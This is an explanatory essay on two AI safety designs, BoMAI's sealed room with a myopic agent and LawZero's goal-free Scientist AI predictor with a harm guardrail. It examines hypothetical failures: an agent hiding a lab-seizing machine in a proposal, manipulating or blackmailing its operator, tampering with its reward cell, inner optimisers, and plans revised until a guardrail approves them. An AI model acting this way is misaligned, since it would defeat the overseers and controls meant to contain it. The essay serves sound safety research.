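A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers a machine can score, but some answers, such as research proposals, need a person to judge them. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in which a person reads and scores every answer but stays locked in with the AI until the scoring is over. "Myopic" means that the AI pursues only its reward in the present episode, as Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle does.

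Cohen and his co-authors started from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Such an agent would have a reason to seize control of whatever delivers its reward and to remove anyone who might interfere. The researchers offer BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence. They call an agent "unambitious" if affecting the outside world in any particular way would not help it get reward.

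### The room

The computer and its operator share a room with one door. At each step, the AI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A button opens the door, but the computer first ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, and the door then locks again.

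No information may leave the room while the door is closed. Cohen and his co-authors sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums and two concrete shells, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot reach the computer's hardware. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's, and think a nation or a large company could afford the room. They also ask whether an operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

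The operator is there to judge tasks that nobody knows how to score by machine, not as a safety measure. For simple tasks, an automatic scorer could give the rewards instead.

### Why power outside is worth nothing

The AI chooses its words only to raise its reward in the current episode. Those words can affect the outside world only after the operator opens the door and leaves, which ends the episode and fixes its rewards. Nothing that happens outside can raise that reward, so power there has no value to the AI. In Armstrong's worst-case model, a message that persuaded people to release the oracle earned the maximum reward, whereas here a message that persuades the operator to open the door earns no further reward.

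Suppose a cancer researcher enters the room and asks for a treatment worth testing. The episode has ten steps, and she usually gives each step of a good proposal 0.8 out of 1. The AI could also describe a machine that, once built, would seize the laboratory and guarantee full marks for the next 1,000 episodes. The AI would then earn 2,000 more points over those episodes than it usually would.

| What the AI writes | Reward in this episode | Extra reward later |
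|---|---|---|
| A convincing proposal | 8 | 0 |
| The same proposal, with the machine hidden in it | 8 | 2,000 |
| A plea, after three steps, to leave and build the machine | 2.4 | 2,000 |
| Something that manipulates her into giving full marks | 10 | 0 |

An agent that counted both columns would hide the machine in the proposal. BoMAI counts only the first, so the machine adds nothing.

The researcher leaves the room with the proposal in her memory and spends a year testing it. Whether it cures patients, fails, or harms someone, the result cannot change the score she gave before she left. She may return better informed and give different scores, but those belong to later episodes, which the AI ignored when it wrote the proposal.

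The table also shows two limits of the argument. The first two rows tie, so BoMAI has no reason to include the machine or to leave it out, and the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. An impact penalty would give BoMAI a reason to leave the machine out, whereas this design only removes the reason to include it. The last row, where the AI manipulates the person in the room, scores highest, and the argument does not rule this out.

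### Learning where the reward comes from

The AI must also *believe* that outside events can't affect its reward. It starts without that knowledge and has to learn a *world-model*, a program that predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive after each action.

The AI's world-model could treat its reward as either the number the operator enters or the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two numbers have always matched, so both versions of the model would fit its experience equally well. But an AI that planned with the second version might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later altered the memory cell. It would be pursuing power outside because of a false belief about where its reward came from.

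Cohen and his co-authors try to exclude such models through the *prior*, the weight each model has before any evidence arrives. Every model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode it must produce its predictions using a limited memory of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory, but it can't output any rewards. The weight of a model $\nu$ falls with the memory it uses during episodes:

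$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

A model in which the reward is what the operator enters can hold the outside world fixed until the door opens, then update it using unlimited memory. If the reward depends on what the operator will do outside, the model has to compute those actions before it outputs the reward, so it needs extra memory during the episode.

Suppose the first model needs 100 cells and the second needs 103. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the first starts with 1,000 times the weight of the second. As long as both predict equally well, the ratio of their weights stays the same. The AI plans with the single most probable model, so it uses the first.

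A severe penalty also slows learning. If a crude model needs 100 cells and an accurate one needs 103, the AI won't adopt the accurate model until that model has assigned the observed events 1,000 times the probability that the crude one has. This factor assumes $\beta$ is 0.1, and it rises to a million if $\beta$ is 0.01.

### What the theorem proves

A world-model is *benign* if its reward matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model the AI uses in episode $i$, the safety theorem is

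$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode onward, every } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

The designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The theorem doesn't give the episode at which the AI becomes safe.

The proof combines two results with an assumption. The AI's model eventually predicts accurately the results of what the AI actually does. With a severe enough penalty, the model also probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The paper *assumes* that every model that is accurate in this way but not benign uses more memory than that. If so, a model that meets the first two conditions must be benign.

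The theorem also assumes that the room is secure, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true environment is among the models the AI considers.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. It seems plausible for a model that simulates both the room and the world outside, but it must also hold for strange models that correspond to nothing recognisable. For preliminary evidence, Cohen and his co-authors took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and, for each task, found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The widest layer of these networks tended to be larger for tasks with more variables, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But another walking task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so width partly reflects difficulty. They acknowledge that a better test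 would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the AI's actions. This is more likely the more the AI expects to learn from it. A separate theorem shows that, in the limit, the AI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it needs the mentor less and less. For example, a $1/i$ chance of the mentor taking over episode $i$ would be consistent with the theorem, and the mentor would then take over about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million. In the discussion of his online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen defended the use of a mentor by arguing that an AI that explored thoroughly by itself would have to try killing everyone to check that this didn't earn a reward.

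### Manipulating the operator for a high score

In the same discussion, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that the AI would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. Another participant added that it would then never solve any problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen agreed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. But he expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks, and he suggested that a second person watch the operator for signs of it and be able only to end the episode. If the AI still manipulated the operator, Cohen did not expect a catastrophe, so he thought people could change the arrangement and try again.

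Dai was less sure, because the manipulated operator eventually leaves the room. The AI might earn high scores by teaching the operator a worldview that feels deeply insightful, which the operator might then want to spread. Blocking one kind of manipulation at a time would also give the AI more chances to find a disastrous one. If each new kind had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster outside the room, the chance of at least one disaster from 50 kinds would be about 39 per cent. Cohen answered that a catastrophe is unlikely unless something is aiming for it. That is a good reason to expect less danger than from an AI that seeks power outside the room, but a highly persuasive idea could spread even if nobody designed it to.

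A further objection was that an easily manipulated operator might make the room safer. An AI that can get full reward through flattery has no reason to try anything harder, while one whose operator is strict and hard to manipulate has more to gain from exploiting a flaw in the box. Cohen disagreed, arguing that the safety comes from the AI having no goals outside the box, which requires only that the box be secure. Both could be right, since the objection matters only if the box has a flaw.

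Cohen and his co-authors take blackmail more seriously than deception. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They argue that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This seems right if the operator is thinking clearly, but less so if the AI has already misled the operator about which actions are harmless.

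### Convincing answers and correct ones

Armstrong's stock-picking oracle is rewarded after a year, so its reward can depend on how the stock performed. BoMAI's operator has to score the answer before leaving the room, when only its apparent quality can be judged. The BoMAI paper acknowledges that this gives the AI an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can detect errors.

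A program in the room could check a mathematical proof but not a cancer treatment. Dai also gave the example of a patient who describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. The correct answer is yes, but the patient would then leave and the AI would get no reward for the remaining steps, so it answers no. Cohen accepted that the operator could instead give a single reward that ends the episode, which would remove the AI's reason to keep the patient in the room.

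The paper argues that wrong answers in general are not dangerous in the way a takeover is, so people can learn from them. If a proposal fails, the operators can return with a better understanding of the problem, ask for a new proposal, and then ask in another episode for the best argument against it. But that argument, like the proposal, only has to be convincing. Dai pointed out that the operators would have to ask for a reply, then for an objection to the reply, and so on. With three plausible responses at each stage, there would be 243 lines of argument after five stages.

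*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) suggests two variants that might give more accurate answers. One puts two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, an idea from earlier work on AI debate. The operator's verdict decides which AI gets the reward, and both lose if the door opens early. This relies on false arguments being harder to sustain against an intelligent opponent. Dai worried that one AI might manipulate the operator before the other could expose it.

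The other variant rewards the AI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability $p$ that it will happen. The AI's score is $\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Suppose the operator would have said 50 per cent, but says 90 per cent after talking to the AI. If the event happens, the score is −0.11 instead of −0.69. If it doesn't, the score is −2.30 instead of −0.69. The AI predicts the outcomes with a model in which its own actions can't affect them, so arranging the event would not raise its predicted score.

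Helping someone predict is not quite the same as answering their question. Describing an earlier version of this idea, Cohen noted that with an obvious scoring rule the AI might advise the operator to predict that every treatment will fail, since most do. It might also respond to a question about cancer by teaching economics, if that would improve the operator's predictions more.

Paul Christiano, who took part in the same discussion, thought the design's main competitive weakness was the gap between answers that look good and answers that are good. Its users could fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

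### Before the limit

The theorem permits any amount of dangerous behaviour before the AI settles on a benign model. One participant argued that such a guarantee is easy to obtain, because even an AI that kept trying and failing to tamper with its memory would eventually stop. Each failure would count against the model that led to it. Cohen replied that he had designed the proof not to rely on such attempts. The prior is supposed to exclude the dangerous models without any need to test them.

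The paper also argues informally that, in the early period, the AI should learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. Because the AI never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about the order in which the AI learns things, and nobody can test it because nobody can build the agent.

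BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, and then consider every possible course of action. Even with only two actions to choose from at each step, an episode of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences. Cohen and his co-authors call the algorithm "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, the exhaustive method for choosing moves in a game, which came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope designers of practical systems can copy the features that make BoMAI unambitious and analyze afresh whether those features still work.

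The restriction to a single episode may be hard to copy in a neural network. BoMAI's planning formula counts only the present episode's reward, but a neural network's goals come from training. Redwood Research argues that training on immediate rewards may not select against an AI that also cares about distant ones, because the two kinds of reward will rarely conflict during training. An AI that behaved well in the room to raise its score might also respond to a reward offered for helping someone outside. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the hope that a short-sighted AI would not deceive its trainers, since deception often means giving up reward now for more later. It warns, however, that ordinary training might still produce a deceptive AI.

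In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen and Hutter return to the problem of false beliefs about reward, this time with Michael Osborne. They argue that an agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this conclusion. They include myopia among the possible remedies, but have concerns about every remedy they discuss.

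## The predictor whose training ignores the consequences of its answers

BoMAI's safety depends on an AI that plans for only one episode, and nobody knows how to train a neural network that reliably does this. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, hopes to avoid the problem by training an AI that has no goals, even short-term ones. Bengio and others proposed this design, which LawZero calls Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a formal argument that the part of the system that makes predictions is unlikely to become dangerous.

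### Training a system without goals

Armstrong and his co-authors imagined a superintelligence that already had goals, and looked for ways to confine it or to make honest answers serve those goals. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the goals from forming in the first place. They argue that an AI can forecast what agents will do without being an agent that chooses its forecasts for their effects, much as a weather model can forecast a storm without having any preference about the weather.

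*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. Physical confinement reduces the available actions. Scientist AI's predictor also has very few actions, since it can only return a probability, but LawZero focuses on removing the preferences while making the system as intelligent as possible.

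Bengio blames the unwanted goals of current models on both the rewards for pleasing raters and an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. The patterns they learn from this text include persuasion and self-preservation. Scientist AI changes both stages. It rewrites the training text so that the model has to explain what people wrote instead of imitating it, and it removes every reward for the effects of an answer.

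### Separating claims from facts

A program first rewrites each source as statements that are either true or false. The greeting "Hello!" is neither, so it becomes a statement that a certain person said "Hello!". A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a statement that this website made the claim in a certain year, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such statements *communication acts*. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts, and everything else is a communication act by default.

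Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained to continue this text would learn to repeat the sentence. A model trained on the rewritten version would learn that many people say it, which is true and informative about those people.

The second step is to train a predictor, $Q$, to estimate how probable a statement is given all these records. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from starting with a general prior and updating it on the evidence:

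$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions, and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records.

For example, suppose the prior chance that a new drug works is 10 per cent. The manufacturer's website would say that it works with a probability of 95 per cent whether or not it does, so reading the website leaves the chance at 10 per cent. A careful trial would report success with a probability of 80 per cent if the drug works and 5 per cent if it doesn't. After the trial reports success, the chance rises to

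$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *honest* if it approximates this posterior and nothing else influences its answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the approximation poor.

The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. People also have to decide what counts as a fact. Few would dispute "The Earth orbits the Sun", one of the paper's examples, but the designers would face harder cases in medicine or economics.

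### Proposing hidden causes

Most of what people want to know never appears in the records as a fact. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden statements that could account for the records. If a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. The predictor assigns a probability to each proposed statement, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

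The Explainer also helps with new questions. If a doctor asks whether a patient will recover on the drug, the Explainer might propose the hidden statement "the drug works". The predictor gives this statement a probability of 64 per cent. If it gives recovery a probability of 70 per cent when the drug works and 30 per cent when it doesn't, the patient's probability of recovery is $0.64 \times 0.7 + 0.36 \times 0.3$, or about 56 per cent. The system can show the doctor the hidden statements along with this number.

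Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the Explainer, which generates ideas, to be trustworthy, because the predictor checks its ideas. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source. The comparison is weaker when the danger lies in what the Explainer leaves out. If it never proposes that the drug damages the liver, checking the statements it does propose won't reveal the omission.

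The system also has no drive to settle open questions. If two theories explain the records equally well, a scientist might design an experiment to choose between them. Scientist AI averages over both, so it doesn't need the laboratory, computers or money an experiment would take.

### Withholding an answer that would do harm

The system also has ordinary program code, the *scaffold*, which decides what to do with a prediction. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. This check is the *guardrail*. With $H$ for the harm, $c$ for the context and $q$ for the proposed answer, the guardrail calculates

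$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{abstain})\big)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, also called the log-odds. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer.

The choice of log-odds affects which answers get through. The following figures are invented, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

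| Answer | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for a pump | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| Advice on a bank in trouble | 10% | 14% | 0.38 | Release |

The advice raises risk by 40 times as many percentage points as the design does, but the guardrail withholds only the design. This makes the guardrail sensitive to small increases in the probability of rare disasters. For harms that are already fairly likely, designers may want a lower threshold.

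The guardrail compares an action with doing nothing, as many impact penalties do, but it counts only increases in a specified harm. Curing a disease would therefore not trigger it, but the designers have to say what they want to prevent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor has no incentive to look for loopholes.

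The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a doctor asks for the antidote to a poison, withholding it could kill the patient. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects accumulate, an initial risk of 0.1 per cent rises to about 96 per cent, even though every answer was far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the increase over the whole deployment. They *assume* that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would stay within this limit, and say that designers of a real system would have to establish this, perhaps by giving the system a fixed risk budget.

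The same check can screen another AI's actions. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* relied on fixed labels for tools with irreversible effects, whereas this guardrail would estimate the effects of each action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent installs it. Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm estimates instead of a single number. It could then go ahead, abstain or defer the decision, with more caution when the upper end of the range is high.

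### Which training loops the design forbids

In the paper's informal version, *consequence-invariance* means that nothing in the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have once released, whether those effects have happened or are only predicted or desired. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, which it must do to be useful as a guardrail.

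| Training practice | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Penalise a forecast that departs from what the fixed records support | Yes |
| Train the predictor to say what would follow if it gave a certain answer | Yes |
| Reward answers that users like | No |
| Reward the predictor for achieving results in a simulated or real environment | No |
| Keep the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate | No |
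| Record what happened after release and use it in a later training run | Yes |

Choosing the version with the most accurate published forecasts would favour predictors whose forecasts help bring about what they predict. By the same reasoning, a company that kept whichever version its customers preferred would also break the rule, even if its training code contained no reward for pleasing them.

The last practice needs more care because a network retrained on the results of its own forecasts can drift toward self-fulfilling ones, as happened with the 26 fictional companies. Scientist AI is supposed to treat each released forecast as one of the causes of what followed, which should prevent the drift, provided the predictor learns how large the forecast's effect was.

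The paper suggests one way to build the rule into the training. The predictor would first learn the causes that best explain past records, then use them to predict the future. The training program would prevent errors in these predictions from changing the explanation of the past. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this satisfies their formal definition.

### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

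The formal definition rests on the idea that a system without preferences should treat equivalent futures alike. Let $\sigma$ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

This means the probability of $y$ given $x$ stays the same when both are relabelled. The ideal posterior has this property. A predictor that is still learning does not, because its errors are uneven, so the paper applies the condition to the training process instead. An update from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the corresponding update between their relabelled versions.

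The paper illustrates the definition with a counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right. The predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right. Any chance it announces between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the actual chance, so the predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong.

To bring the counter to +5, the predictor would announce 75 per cent at both −3 and +3. But swapping left and right gives an equally likely world, so the two announcements must add up to 100 per cent. If it announces 75 per cent at −3, it must announce 25 per cent at +3. So any pull toward +5 on one side comes with an equal pull toward −5 on the other.

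In the same example, a predictor that announces 75 per cent at −3 and 25 per cent at +3 satisfies the condition, even though these answers push the counter toward 0 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they have not analysed. A relabelling can't simply swap two outcomes whose prior probabilities differ, so useful symmetries may be hard to find for events such as wars and bank runs. The condition is also difficult to test by looking at a predictor's answers.

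### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. The paper measures this increase with the ideal posterior because nobody has access to the true probabilities.

The argument sorts predictors into *loss bands*. A predictor's loss measures how far it is from the ideal posterior, and a band contains all the predictors with roughly the same loss. The main theorem is that, at any point in training,

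$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the dangerous share before training is 1 in a million in the high-loss band, 4 in a million in the middle band and 2 in a million in the low-loss band. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 in a million. If training can multiply the share in any band by at most 50, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. If training can multiply it by 250,000, the bound is 1 and so is uninformative.

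The proof is short. The dangerous share in each band can't exceed $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so neither can the average over all the bands. The bound's usefulness depends on how small the two numbers are.

The bound matters because training might produce a dangerous predictor on the way to a good one. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the whole system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the ideal posterior. Developers can't use this result to determine when it is safe to stop training.

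### Thousands of errors or one shared flaw

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. They imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make 100 healthy users severely ill. The guardrail would have to mistakenly approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

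They present this as a rough guide and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate depends almost entirely on independence. A neural network uses many of the same internal features to answer related questions, so one flaw can affect thousands of answers. Suppose 1 predictor in 1,000 underestimates every harm that builds up slowly. Those predictors could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so the dangerous share would be closer to $10^{-3}$ than $10^{-20{,}000}$.

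The paper's appendix uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are a million questions and 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm, an average predictor has 1 per cent of its squared error on those questions. Suppose a predictor becomes dangerous when this figure reaches 5 per cent. If every direction is equally likely, the chance that a predictor is dangerous is below $10^{-8{,}900}$ by the paper's formula.

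This again depends on errors being spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can disappear if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where a network can vary a lot with little change in its loss. Whether this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training gives no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance removes a direct cause of a large $C_{\text{bad}}$, but dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident. For instance, training might favour a simple shortcut that improves most forecasts but also makes the predictor underestimate one kind of harm.

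Bengio and colleagues report no measurement of either number and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is particularly hard to estimate because it concerns random networks that happen to predict as well as trained ones, and ordinary random sampling would almost never find one. Bengio and colleagues propose using sampling methods from statistical physics and deliberately searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many such predictors would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, though finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also test whether quantities that guide training, such as the size of the network's updates, predict which networks underestimate harm. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

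### Goals that form inside the predictor

Even if training rewards only accuracy, a network might develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. This is plausible because searching and planning help a network predict people who search and plan.

Bengio and colleagues reply that, to cause harm, an inner optimiser would have to either reveal itself in the Explainer's hidden statements, where people might notice it, or keep making the predictor underestimate harm in a coordinated way. In the second case, the predictor would be one of the dangerous predictors that the bound covers, which they expect to be rare.

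This reply makes the objection a question about $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ again. An inner optimiser is a single mechanism that could coordinate thousands of mistakes, so counting the mistakes separately would underestimate how common such predictors are. Such a predictor could also be very accurate on all other questions. If 1 per cent of training questions concern safety and it answers 1 per cent of those wrongly, these errors affect only one training question in 10,000. The paper requires a minimum weight for safety questions in training, which would increase the training penalty for these errors.

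### Beliefs that the predictor does not express

A predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. For example, a network might have learned to recognise a dangerous chemical process without connecting it to any words that people would use in a question. Researchers call the task of extracting such knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by expressing its reasoning as statements in ordinary language. It assigns each statement a probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. A misleading explanation would therefore have to be consistent with many other answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, since some beliefs may be impossible to put into words. They argue that the safety bound still holds, because a hidden belief can do harm only if it leads to wrong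 estimates of harm, and the bound already includes those errors.

A related difficulty is that the predictor might learn to report what experts believe when asked what is true. If everyone in a field believes X, the records would look much the same whether X is true or the whole field is mistaken. Bengio and colleagues expect truth to be the better explanation because a single fact can account for claims by many people in many settings. This argument works well when measurements or proofs also bear on the question, but it is less convincing when the only evidence is what people say, since a widely shared mistake can also explain many claims at once. The paper describes the expectation as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing the predictor's answers to "X is true" and "experts say X" and by rewording the same question.

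### Forecasts that change what they predict

If people react to a forecast, the predictor may seem to need a preference among the results. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by having it answer a different question: "If the system released the forecast $q$, how likely would the event be?" It answers for several values of $q$, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be correct after people had read it. In the notation of the paper, such a forecast satisfies

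$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

where $\widetilde{Q}$ is the released forecast and "do" means that the system sets it to $q$. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the system can therefore describe the world in which people hear its answer.

In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be correct once published. The scaffold has to choose among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that is least committal about the future. If no forecast would be correct, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

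As Heitzig observes, this moves the problem of choosing among several correct forecasts from the predictor to the scaffold. An open rule is easier to examine than a preference hidden in a network, but publishing a forecast of 10 per cent still helps determine what happens to the bank. The method also depends on accurate answers about forecasts the system never released. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

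### What the safety argument leaves out

The argument covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not the risk that people deliberately misuse an honest predictor. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, bar users from asking what an expert would do in their position, and use another copy of the system to filter harmful questions.

It doesn't cover honest mistakes either. The ideal posterior is only as good as the records, so it may miss a hazard that nobody has documented. The paper also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce harmful forecasts.

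The paper also limits its accuracy claims to the questions the predictor normally receives, so they don't cover someone searching for its mistakes. This limit is especially important for a guardrail. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. If an agent can propose 1,000 different versions of a harmful plan, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. An agent can exploit these errors unintentionally, by revising a plan until the guardrail approves it.

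The paper also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he was working on one. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. He expected to give it similar guarantees. But an agent that chooses the action with the best forecast will tend to pick actions whose forecasts are too favourable, so the agent would need its own safety argument.

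Finally, the argument covers only a single predictor. Several predictors might influence one another's forecasts, as the two counterfactual oracles did, or share the same flaw. A second copy used as a filter would then give less protection than it seems to, because both could underestimate the same harm.

### From theory to a working system

The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and call for tests of the rewriting, the predictor's caution and the assumptions about language. A first test that needs less compute would be to train an existing language model further on rewritten data. This could show whether the method improves accuracy and honesty, but it would provide less evidence about the safety bound, which assumes that training starts from a random network, because an existing model may already have acquired goals from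 the text it imitated.

LawZero (2026) made too broad a claim when it concluded, in its announcement of the paper, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Greater accuracy should improve the guardrail's estimates, but it also makes the predictor more useful to someone who wants to cause harm, and every withheld answer disadvantages the person who asked. *AI Safety* describes the predictor as one layer of protection that needs independent verification and operational controls alongside it.

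Wiblin reports that critics think the approach could prove less technically solid in practice, and that Scientist AI may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio responds to the second concern that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success, and that more computing power and engineers would speed up the work. He expects the predictor to be useful fairly early as a guardrail for other companies' agents, before anyone builds a Scientist AI agent. But even in that role, the predictor would have to understand the consequences of actions proposed by some of the most capable systems in the world.

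According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the spring of 2026, while a full-scale model would cost billions. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the full sum as secured, but LawZero described it as a maximum. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

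## What each design assumes about the people who use it

Even an AI predictor with no goals would have owners, who would decide what counts as harm and who may ask it questions. Each of the other designs also relies on people as gatekeepers, judges, readers or owners.

The table shows whether each design's safety depends on the person in each role. "No" means the design should stay safe even if that person is careless, dishonest or easy to manipulate, provided its other assumptions hold.

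| Design | Gatekeeper | Judge | Reader | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for differing from a world without the AI | No: escape counts as impact | No: a formula scores the task | Yes, if the penalty exempts the AI's message | Yes: chooses the task and the weight |
| Attainable utility preservation | No: gaining power costs reward | No: a formula scores the task | Yes: the agent might persuade someone to act for it | Yes: chooses the task and the weight |
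| Calibrated Collective Oversight | Partly: a program blocks actions but may refer them to a person | Yes, unless a program can detect every violation | Rarely: the agent mostly acts for itself | Yes: sets the acceptable loss |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | No, if the list is short enough | For some questions | Partly: people can vet every answer in advance | Yes: writes the list |
| Counterfactual oracle | No: release earns nothing | No: a machine scores hidden answers | Partly: an honest answer can still do harm | Yes: chooses the questions |
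| BoMAI | No: opening the door ends the reward | Yes: the operator scores every answer | Yes: has to test the answer outside | Yes: chooses the questions |
| Scientist AI | Partly: a guardrail withholds harmful answers | No: training ignores approval | Partly: can inspect the reasons given | Yes: defines harm and controls access |

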